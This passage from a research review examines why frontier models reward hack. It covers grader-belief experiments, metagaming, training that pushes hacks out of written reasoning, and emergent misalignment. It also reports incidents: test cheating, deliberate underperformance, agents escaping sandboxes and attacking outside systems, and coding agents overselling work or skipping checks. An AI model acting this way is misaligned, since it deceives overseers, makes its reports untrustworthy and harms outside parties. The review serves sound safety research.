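A belief about which quotation marks a grader prefers should be among the easier ones to implant, because it is new information. The belief that a coding grader prefers an honest failure to a passing test is harder to implant, because it conflicts with much of what o3 presumably learned in training. Yet the late checkpoint acted on it and broke its promise only 9% of the time. Shallow beliefs would tend to make the measured gap too small, so they are a better reason to distrust a small gap than a large one. Side effects are a bigger problem if they differ between the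 two copies, and nobody has ruled that out here.

### What this means for the four accounts

A fixed habit should produce much the same behavior in both copies, since they come from the same checkpoint and receive the same prompts. But changing what the late o3 checkpoint believed about the grader was enough to change whether it kept its word, so habits can't fully explain its behavior on these tasks. A habit broad enough to adjust to each new grader would be hard to distinguish from a goal.

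The promise test is also some evidence against apparent-success-seeking. Finishing the task looks more successful than leaving it unfinished, and the late checkpoint usually left it unfinished when it believed the grader wanted honesty. But the documents may also have changed what the model thinks success looks like, because a model that believes graders value an honest admission of failure could see that admission as a good result.

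Like other tests that change only beliefs about the grader, this one doesn't separate reward-seeking from evaluator-approval seeking. The models themselves may not clearly distinguish the two. In a transcript published by OpenAI, a model reasoned about maximizing its reward and used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. Many of the other fitness-seekers that Redwood Research describes would also follow the grader. To separate reward from approval, the documents would have to describe a grader whose score and opinion differ, such as one that dislikes double quotes but gives extra points for them because of a known bug.

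The gap also doesn't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The grader may not be what the model cares about most. The researchers compared it with only three alternatives, and they mention that OpenAI's published rules for model behavior might have a stronger influence.

The results are even less direct evidence about released models, because the o3 checkpoints had no safety training and most of the tasks were short. The researchers tested two released models without extra training in cheating, and the average gap for comprehensions was 33 points for gpt-oss-120b but only 2 for Kimi K2.5. That difference is hard to interpret because the documents describe OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to Kimi, a model trained by another company.

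## What models' written reasoning and internal activity show

Højmark and colleagues inferred o3's leanings from the code it wrote. A more direct approach is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, or to examine the activity inside its network. If a model cheats to get reward or approval, some trace of the grader should appear in its reasoning or internal activity, whereas a learned habit could cause cheating without one.

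### Reasoning about things the task doesn't mention

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how someone will score or monitor its work when the task doesn't mention this. In tabletop games, the word means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and it can be wrong about what the grader rewards.

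Another model read the reasoning of successive o3 checkpoints from part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and flagged metagaming. Some of the tasks gave o3 a chance to misbehave, and others were hard engineering problems that OpenAI uses to measure ability. Metagaming became more common on both. The share of responses in which o3 reasoned that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on the first kind of task and stayed at zero on the second. So o3 was reasoning more about scoring and oversight in general, not just becoming warier of alignment tests.

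The rise doesn't seem to come from longer reasoning. In one test, where the model records measurements at a treatment plant and has a reason to falsify them, metagaming increased steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant. The model also searched more often for a grader it assumed must exist somewhere in its environment.

In another test, researchers gave the model a quiz and told it that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. As training progressed, the model reasoned more about being tested. This increase disappeared when the researchers instead said that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. If the increase were just a verbal tic that had spread to all of the model's reasoning, it should have appeared in both versions.

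The model didn't reliably behave differently when it talked more about oversight. In one test, it could give a safety board altered copies of its private survey answers. As training went on, it considered more theories about what the environment rewarded, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found no sign that the o3 checkpoints were generally malicious. In other research, models that learned one narrow kind of misbehavior sometimes acted maliciously in unrelated conversations, but the o3 checkpoints didn't do this in a selection of tests from that research. They also rarely succeeded at cheating in training during this period, as far as the researchers could observe, which makes it harder to explain the growth of metagaming as a side effect of rewarded exploits. A habit of thinking about graders could still have grown through honest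 successes, because training reinforces every token in a successful attempt and guessing what hidden tests check can help a model write correct code.

The effects of later training, including safety training, varied widely between tests. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming in the treatment plant test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the quiz, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even the large drop in metagaming in the treatment plant test is hard to interpret, because the model may have stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

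Metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal use of Codex and about 0.03% of model turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable.

### Where does a scenario end?

Nostalgebraist objects that "outside the scenario" has no clear meaning for a language model. The model receives tokens that some real process produced, and any capable model will guess what that process was. If someone wrote the prompt as a test, that purpose is a fact about where the tokens came from, just as a user's purpose would be. Only the author's intention determines which facts belong to the scenario, and the model has no access to that intention.

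He also thinks the definition gives the model no reliable way to avoid metagaming. The model is metagaming if it wonders whether it is supposed to consider the grader, and also if it guesses without wondering and guesses wrong.

Schoen agrees that the concept needs a better definition but argues that many cases are clear enough. In one, a model was instructed not to use code for its calculations. It considered breaking the rule, reasoned that someone monitoring the conversation could see the code run, and decided to comply. The task didn't mention a monitor. Schoen also points out that the original work doesn't treat metagaming as harmful in itself, and that it included some especially confusing transcripts to show how hard they are to interpret.

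The objection weakens the absolute rates more than the trend, because a monitor with a vague definition may flag too much but would do so at every checkpoint. The model's changing vocabulary is a bigger problem for the trend. As training continued, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it. It also used "Redwood", the name of the AI safety group, for almost anything related to testing or deception. The researchers had to read many transcripts to notice these uses, so an automatic monitor could miss others.

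The definition also affects conclusions about motive. The model that avoided using code because it might be monitored did what its user had asked. Its reasoning is worrying only because it might have disobeyed if it had believed nobody was watching.

### A hint about odd numbers

A companion experiment, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, mostly avoids this dispute by indicating in the prompt what earns reward. The instructions ask the model for one kind of number, while a block of text that looks like metadata hints that odd numbers earn reward. The researchers count an odd answer as gaming.

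The late o3 checkpoint gamed the task more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3, across different wordings of the instructions. It didn't follow the hint when the researchers labeled the number a cost, a loss or an evaluation instead of a reward. With labels such as "score" or "grade", the model followed the hint more as training progressed. A model that obeyed any conspicuous hint wouldn't respond differently to these labels.

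In another version, the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. The code spells out a formula that sets the reward to the number's remainder after division by two, so odd numbers earn 1 and even numbers earn 0. The late checkpoint decoded the hint in its written reasoning and then exploited it.

Warnings had limited effect. The researchers told the model that following the hint would be misaligned, then said more and more emphatically that they didn't want this, but the late checkpoint still sometimes gave an odd number. Telling the model that graders would check a certain percentage of responses had some effect, but it exploited the hint even when it was almost certain to be caught.

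These results count against apparent-success-seeking as an explanation for this checkpoint's behavior, since an odd number openly violates the user's instructions and doesn't make the work look well done. They also don't fit a narrow habit, because decoding an unfamiliar format takes flexible reasoning. But they are less decisive than they look, because the model repeatedly considered almost every plausible reading of the prompt before answering. The gaming rate may therefore partly measure which reading it tends to settle on.

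The lower rate in the released o3 also has more than one possible explanation. Safety training may have made the model less reward-seeking, or taught it to recognize this kind of trap. Schoen thinks the second is probably a large part of the reason, because o3 often writes at length that it is taking an alignment test when it declines to follow the hint. Nobody has yet tested whether removing that reasoning would change its answer.

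### More actions than explanations

In tests of reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least some of these actions came without any written thought about a grader. In up to a third of samples, the checkpoints also looked for the grader, for example by opening a grading script. In one transcript that the researchers picked as an illustration, a model found such a script and added irrelevant text-processing code because the script checked for it.

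The tests were designed to bring out this behavior, so it is probably much less common in ordinary work. An action taken without written reasoning isn't necessarily a habit, since a model can take its grader into account without writing anything down. A model that does mention the grader may still have acted for some other reason. The two checkpoints wrote about graders at nearly the same rate, but when experiments changed their beliefs, the late one responded much more strongly to the grader's preferences.

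### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for thoughts about grading in a model's activations. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.8. Højmark and colleagues report that, according to the model's system card, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

Anthropic investigated this further for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, again using a version that differs from the released model. It relied mainly on a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short English descriptions. The researchers applied it to 50 random tokens from each coding transcript, and a Claude model judged whether the descriptions referred to grading. The judge then read the surrounding text and classified any awareness of grading as passive, such as a belief that a grader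 exists, or exploitative, meaning that the model being studied was considering how to satisfy the grader.

Digital Applied puts the rate at about 24% of episodes, with 6% showing the exploitative kind, in the environments where Anthropic considers a model judge easiest to exploit. Both kinds were considerably less common in the environments Anthropic considers safer.

The translations can be wrong, and checking 50 tokens per transcript allows many chances for error. If the tool falsely mentioned grading at one token in 200, about 22% of transcripts would contain at least one false mention. The second pass should remove many of these, and a constant error rate wouldn't explain the difference between environments. Anthropic also compared the activations with directions like those from its experiment on Claude's mannerisms, and this simpler method showed the same pattern. A third tool, which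 breaks activations down into separate features, failed to pick out grader awareness.

Højmark and colleagues interpret the results as showing that the model tracks how exploitable its environment is. This may be too strong, because Anthropic sorted the environments partly by their prompts and by what they reward, and a model could recognize a familiar type of task without judging how easy its grader is to fool. The exploitative descriptions are better evidence for the interpretation, because they concern what the model might do about the grader.

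Grader awareness, especially the passive kind, increased during training in the riskier environments. Grader awareness was low in transcripts of coding work inside Anthropic. A monitor that read only the written reasoning also recorded an increase during training, but flagged far fewer episodes than the measurements of internal activity did.

Passive awareness fits all four accounts, because even a model acting out of habit can detect that it is in the kind of setting where the habit was rewarded. The internal activity could distinguish between the accounts only if it affected behavior. Suppressing grader awareness made some of Claude's verbal mannerisms less common. The results for o3 were less clear. Schoen and Nitishinskaya pushed its activations toward "test" or toward "deployment", and in some cases pushing in either direction removed the misbehavior. They take this as a sign that the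 model's reasoning isn't organized around that distinction.

Individual transcripts from Anthropic's tests support different accounts. In one, Mythos 5 was working on code whose version history contained the reference solution. Mythos 5 used it, justified a naming choice as concise, and didn't mention the reference in its final report. Its translated activations described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader. This sounds like concern for appearances, but the motive could be a score, a judge's approval or the look of the work itself.

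Another transcript looks more like habit. A user asked Claude to search a collection of papers exhaustively, but it made one search, said nothing was relevant, and stopped. The translations referred to an exhausted token budget, although a counter showed 2.43 million tokens remaining. Greenblatt suspected that context limits in training had taught Claude to stop early.

A third transcript bears on whether the model knows when it is making things up. Mythos 5 described an image in detail when it had received only a placeholder. The translations of its internal activity repeatedly referred to fabrication. Anthropic warns that the translation tool sometimes invents content, so a few examples can't establish how often any of this happens.

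### When training changes the reasoning

Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, but solutions with the characteristics of reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage describing both runs.

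If the 26% increase is in the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving.

The model needn't have intended to hide anything. Suppose eight of 16 attempts fail honestly and score 0, four take a shortcut silently and score 1, and four take the same shortcut but mention it, and the penalty reduces their score to 0.5. Under DeepSeek's formula, the silent attempts get an advantage of about +1.51, the ones that mention the shortcut get +0.30, and the honest failures get −0.90. The update therefore reinforces taking the shortcut, but much more strongly when the model doesn't mention it. This would change a model that had only learned habits as well as one that pursued reward.

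Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the result as a reason Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. But a model's reasoning can become misleading even without that penalty. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on tasks they could cheat at. When the training also penalized the models for drifting too far from their original behavior, they learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt. One likely explanation is that the original model would have written honest-looking reasoning, so keeping it added little to this second penalty, while changing the final action was enough to earn the reward.

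Models differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark didn't exist yet. If a model is better at controlling its written reasoning, the fact that it doesn't mention the grader there is weaker evidence that it isn't thinking about the grader.

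Accidents like Google's have happened at other companies. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6, one of the two models in Greenblatt's projects. OpenAI has also disclosed that graders could read the reasoning in some of its training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which found no evidence of serious damage. The harm from such exposure probably depends on what the grader penalizes and how often the model cheats, because training has little chance to teach a model not to confess if few of the graded chains of thought contain confessions.

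## Whether trained exploits spread to new situations

Because a model's written reasoning can be misleading, researchers also deliberately train models to cheat. They then test whether the models use only exploits similar to those rewarded in training, as the habit account predicts, or unfamiliar ones as well. Denison and colleagues raised this question in 2024, and later experiments have had conflicting results.

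### From coding exploits to sabotage

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained models on coding environments with exploitable flaws, taken from Anthropic's real training runs. Claude reportedly rarely found the exploits on its own, so the researchers described them beforehand in the prompt or in invented documents. The models learned to cheat and, as Jose and Stastny recount, also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and reason about harmful goals.

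Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it earlier in 2025, after they trained models to write insecure code and the models began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice.

Neither the habit account nor the reward-seeking account would have predicted that the models would commit sabotage or help a criminal. A habit of quitting a program before its tests run doesn't explain sabotage. Reward-seeking does little better, since a model has no obvious reward to gain by helping a criminal. Defenders of either account could still explain the behavior afterward. A reward-seeker might have guessed that a contrived scenario rewards drastic action, or the models might have learned a broad habit of breaking rules.

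Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect on a small scale. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating, and hinted at the exploits in the prompt. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time within 24 training steps. Its misalignment score, an average of ten measures, rose as it learned, but did not rise this way in runs where it never learned to cheat. In one of the ten measures, the model plays a trading assistant that can expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

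A reward-seeker might frame the colleague if it treated trading returns as its score. But the models that cheated also did worse on most of the other measures, including those for deceiving users and helping people misuse the model. It is hard to see what score they could have been pursuing in all of these cases.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that a signal measured only on coding hacks rose about 45 training steps before models started giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions, so it could serve as an early warning. Across saved checkpoints, the signal accounted for 77% of the variation in how often models gave such answers. This doesn't show that one led to the other, because continued training could produce both in that order.

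### A toolkit or a drive?

Other models have learned to cheat without becoming malicious. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with many different flaws and left the models to discover them. These are probably the cheating models whose grader gap Højmark and colleagues measured. In one environment, gpt-oss-120b learned to replace the program that runs its commands with a dummy that always reports success. This trick could work on every task there, which the researchers had thought no single trick could do.

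Some of this cheating carried over to new environments. The trained models cheated more often at chess against a strong program, and on a task about speeding up calculations, one of them found exploits the researchers hadn't expected. But the models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, even when looking through the files would have revealed a better one. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a weak drive to use them. They argue that a general drive for reward should have increased cheating fairly evenly wherever a score could be gamed.

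This is good evidence for habits, but a model can seek reward and still be bad at finding it. Training also slightly penalized long attempts, which may have discouraged searching. The cheating gpt-oss-120b that Højmark and colleagues tested did follow a grader's preferences closely, but it had learned those preferences from their documents, whereas here the model usually had to find out for itself what the grader preferred. The two results are compatible if the model pursues reward when it can easily see how to get it and otherwise doesn't search very hard.

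Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no misbehavior beyond cheating, even on the six tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used. They also report that a replication by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) produced reliable cheating but inconsistent broader misalignment. The two models can't be inherently resistant to emergent misalignment, since both became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them to imitate insecure code.

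*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) also trained models by imitation, using toy conversations in which an assistant games its task. Many of these conversations had nothing to do with computers. The models then cheated on unfamiliar and more realistic tasks, sometimes in worse ways than the examples showed, and some became misaligned in other ways too. Because this training involved no reward, it can't have strengthened a motive by rewarding the behavior that motive produced, but it could have taught the models to imitate a character who wants high scores.

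### Learning to cheat from honest answers

A model can learn to cheat from solutions that contain no cheating. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) used problems that each include an incorrect test, like the squaring task. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and said it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. It cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten attempts at each problem and threw out every solution that cheated, which left 146 training examples. Then they removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompts and trained the model on these examples.

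After training, the model cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the encouragement in the training prompts, training on honest solutions reduced cheating, as one would expect.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of the examples contained reasoning that mentioned the tests, 32% contained a stated intention to pass them, and 20% contained a remark that one of them was wrong. Training reinforced this reasoning along with the honest code. Turner, who suggested the idea behind the experiment, thinks the result supports his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to the reward. One reader replied that the experiment shows only that training on a line of written reasoning makes that reasoning more common, and that the network might come to produce the same words through a different internal process.

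The habit account explains this easily, because the model learned to think about special-casing, and thinking about it sometimes led the model to do it. But the examples could also have taught the model to care about passing tests, and that aim could spread in the same way. The result also depends on how much a model cheats before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same examples, though still more than if the encouragement had stayed in. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat today.

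### Released models told not to cheat

Telling a model not to cheat is a simple test of whether it cares what its user wants. METR added such instructions to one of its research tasks and ran o3 20 times with each version. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

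Misunderstanding the user's intentions explains only some of this cheating. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating matched those intentions, but on many others, including the one with the precomputed answer, it said that the cheating did not.

These results are evidence against a desire to please the user. They also fit poorly with apparent-success-seeking, because o3 described its tricks accurately, sometimes in comments in the code it submitted. A reward-seeker would ignore an instruction it didn't expect the grader to enforce, and a habit might persist regardless of the instruction. Another of METR's observations points more specifically to habit. On a task about programming contests, the agent often assumed it had been given the answers and wrote code to read them, although there were none. METR suspects that cheating in training instilled this behavior.

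Instructions worked better in some of the experiments by Zhong and colleagues. On short puzzles with contradictory tests, a stricter prompt that told models to stop and explain any faulty test cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from more than 85% to 33%. On larger software projects, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

It was more effective to let models end an attempt by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for a person. On the software projects, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

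A model determined to pass the tests shouldn't flag them as faulty instead. One that seeks its evaluator's approval should, because the instructions show that the evaluator wants to hear about faulty tests, but an obedient model would do the same. The other accounts can also explain the drop in cheating. A reward-seeker might infer that the grader rewards flagging, and an apparent-success-seeker might think that a justified flag looks better than a failure. If cheating is a learned habit, flagging ends the series of failed submissions that would otherwise keep triggering the habit.

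Newer models still cheat, though some respond better to instructions. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, telling the model not to hack reduced its cheating rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20%, and reduced Opus 4.6's from 45% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, the same instruction reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24% to 31.6%.

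AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity exercises. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. When asked afterward, the models called their cheating wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. METR also had no estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities that it considered reliable, because the model cheated.

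In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. This is hard to explain as a trick repeated from training. But the methods differ between companies' models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models got around the restrictions of their sandboxes. Training may therefore shape which methods a model tends to use, while something more like an aim keeps it trying when they fail.

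### Asking for the hack during training

Inoculation prompting changes how far cheating spreads, though the model may still learn to cheat. Developers train the model on prompts with an added sentence that requests or permits the unwanted behavior, then leave that sentence out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

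Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less to change. The math of the training update supports this. Training to raise a token's log-probability increases the network's internal score for that token in proportion to one minus its current probability. If a Spanish word has a probability of 2%, this factor is 0.98. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, the factor falls to 0.05, about a twentieth as large.

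Jose and Stastny tested inoculation by telling the model during training that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation worked, as did preventing the hacks and adding varied safety training. However, the AISI replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

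Models trained with and without the added sentence learned the same exploits and received the same reward for them, so reward alone doesn't easily explain the difference between them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a partial explanation. If the instructions ask for what the grader rewards, a model can earn full reward by following them, so training doesn't push it away from following instructions. This explains why inoculated models remain well behaved, and it is compatible with all four accounts. But it doesn't explain why the other models become malicious rather than just disobedient.

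The model may also learn a view of what kind of assistant it is. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model perceives malice in its training examples and shifts its character to match, unless the prompt gives a harmless reason for the behavior. Suppose a model initially puts a 1% chance on being a malicious assistant, and that a malicious assistant would cheat against instructions 90% of the time and a decent one 3% of the time. A single act of cheating against instructions would then raise the chance of malice to about 23%. If the prompt had asked for the hack, both kinds of assistant would usually comply, so the chance would stay near 1%.

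One experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this view particularly well. Models trained on harmless but unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, became somewhat misaligned, even though the training examples contained no exploit to repeat or grader to satisfy. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment, as it did for models trained on insecure code or reward hacking.

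Yudelson and Ivanov's results count against the idea that models judge themselves by what they do. They kept rewarding their models for cheating while telling them that cheating was a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model. If the idea were right, this should have made the models behave worse. Instead, cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, and results on tests for broader misalignment barely changed. The models never mentioned the warning, so they may have learned to ignore it rather than drawing any conclusion about themselves. One reader suggested that Claude models have a more consistent character than others, so a change in one setting affects how they behave in the rest.

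A model's view of itself may also depend on context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing poison, while the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In inoculated models, prompts that resembled the inoculation sentence could also bring the misalignment back, even if they had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the models had trained on their own outputs or on examples with reasoning, which is closer to reinforcement learning.

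This makes the self-image explanation resemble the habit account, since a familiar context triggers the behavior in both. But a habit repeats what training reinforced, while a triggered character can misbehave in ways that never came up in training. The character could also pursue reward or approval, so this explanation doesn't rule out the others. A reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's work asked whether they had looked for broader misalignment using the same prompts as in training. If a malicious character appears only with those prompts, most of their tests could have missed it.

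## Whether misbehavior is confined to tasks that look graded

Released models may also behave differently depending on how closely a task resembles their training. The blogger nostalgebraist suggested this in the summer of 2026 because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much in tests that evaluators couldn't measure its abilities, yet he used it almost every day and couldn't recall it ever cheating on his work.

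### How models behaved under test

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to one task. METR's estimate of how long a task Sol could complete depended heavily on how such attempts were counted. Excluding them left no data for several informative long tasks, and the resulting estimate of 71 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ even on similar tasks.

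In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* describe other tests with reduced safeguards in which models took unauthorized action against outside systems.

Even in tests, such attacks don't always happen. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts. None of the actions caused known harm. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. The two rates aren't comparable, partly because AISI gave its models internet access on purpose, but both suggest that a task can look like a test without leading to an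 attack.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' beliefs about the grader helped drive that case. Most of the agents had already obtained correct answers by cheating. Many kept working on the break-in, some for days, because they had read about the test online and believed the grader also checked how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version didn't, so the extra work couldn't raise their scores.

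*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the same events. About 700 agents joined the attack. In their chains of thought, they most often said they joined to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

A learned habit can't easily explain why the agents worked for days toward a requirement they had only just read about. Their interest in the scorer also fits reward-seeking better than a wish for human approval. However, some agents refused to take part, and the 700 agents aren't independent observations because they exchanged messages and adopted goals from one another.

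### The graded-episode hypothesis

Sol would be nearly useless, nostalgebraist argues, if it treated every request as it treated METR's tasks, because it would waste time looking for answer keys that don't exist. Sol has little opportunity to cheat when he discusses software design with it, but it also behaves well when he asks it to write code. It is so reluctant to change existing tests that he often has to push it to delete outdated ones.

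He watches the model closely enough to think he would notice an obvious attempt to cheat, and his software has users and other contributors who would complain about bad work. He does see lesser faults. Sol sometimes fails to mention flaws it has probably detected, or gives too much attention to minor points of correctness that are easy to check.

His explanation is that models learn to recognize graded episodes, such as benchmark questions and training tasks with a checkable answer, and pursue reward there. In ordinary use they don't pursue reward, and only reflexes remain from that training. He compares this to a person who exploited quirks of exams at school but doesn't look for a secret marking scheme at work. He says he doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true, but researchers could easily test it.

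He prefers to talk about graded episodes rather than evaluations because evaluations have no fixed appearance. Evaluators who want to see natural behavior try to make their tests resemble ordinary use, and can change the tests once models learn to recognize them. People who design training tasks have no reason to disguise them, since they want the model to understand what it should do. Graded tasks may therefore stay recognizable while evaluations change.

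His own informal comparison supports the same conclusion. When he had a model, usually a version of Claude, revise its work repeatedly to raise a score, it fixated on the number and found solutions that met the scoring criteria but missed their purpose. He then gave it the same task and criteria without a score, and told it to treat the criteria as a guide to what he wanted and use its own judgment. The results might have scored slightly lower, but he thought they were far better. He acknowledges that this is only an anecdote. He also changed more than the score, because the new instructions told the model not to apply the criteria literally.

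*Chasing the Public Score*, a more controlled study, found cheating in a similar situation. A user repeatedly pressed a coding agent to improve its score on a file whose correct answers were in the agent's workspace. On a simple classification task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the answers within ten rounds. Models can therefore cheat in something close to everyday work when a score is visible, although the user's pressure may have mattered as much as the score.

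The best evidence that surroundings matter comes from OpenAI's follow-up to the Hugging Face incident. It measured how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. This fits the hypothesis that misbehavior is confined to tasks that look graded, because those surroundings resemble ordinary use. But the system prompt may also have given the model clearer instructions, and the software may have changed what it could do, so the result doesn't show that the model stopped seeing the task as graded.

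### Misbehavior in everyday coding

Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the work on metagaming, thinks nostalgebraist gives too much weight to personal experience. Schoen's own experience is closer to Greenblatt's, and he believes most people would agree that models cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding. Nostalgebraist replied that this sounded plausible and was consistent with the essay's argument, because only some everyday tasks would lead models to cheat. Schoen called this a far weaker claim than the one the essay seemed to make.

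Schoen has a point, because if a task counts as looking graded whenever a model cheats on it, no amount of cheating on everyday tasks could refute the hypothesis. Its supporters would have to say in advance which tasks look graded. One reader also mentioned reports that Sol had got around a website's bot protections to fetch a list of children's comics, a task that doesn't seem much like a graded one.

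Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports rates of misbehavior in 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from the researchers' own work. A model judge looked for overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens or skips a check on its work without permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

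| Behavior | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce's sessions, all cases | Transluce's sessions, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The threshold for overselling was low. One example in the judge's instructions is an agent that listed a menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't see the page. In a much more severe case, an agent's tool for asking the user questions returned nothing sixteen times. The agent made up an answer each time, then saved the answers as the user's decisions.

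The rates may be too low because Transluce found it hard to detect lies of omission and many sessions had no review process to evade. But a single user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half, perhaps because that user had set unusually explicit rules for reviewing code. Some users may also have been happy for the agent to skip a check.

These figures help explain how nostalgebraist and Schoen could both be describing their experience accurately. With the same judge, overselling was about six times as common in the public sessions as in Transluce's own. If each session carried a 1.8% risk of severe overselling, a user would have about a 16% chance of seeing none in 100 sessions. At a 0.1% risk, the chance would be about 90%. The figures don't directly test nostalgebraist's claim about Sol, because Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for almost four-fifths of the public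 sessions.

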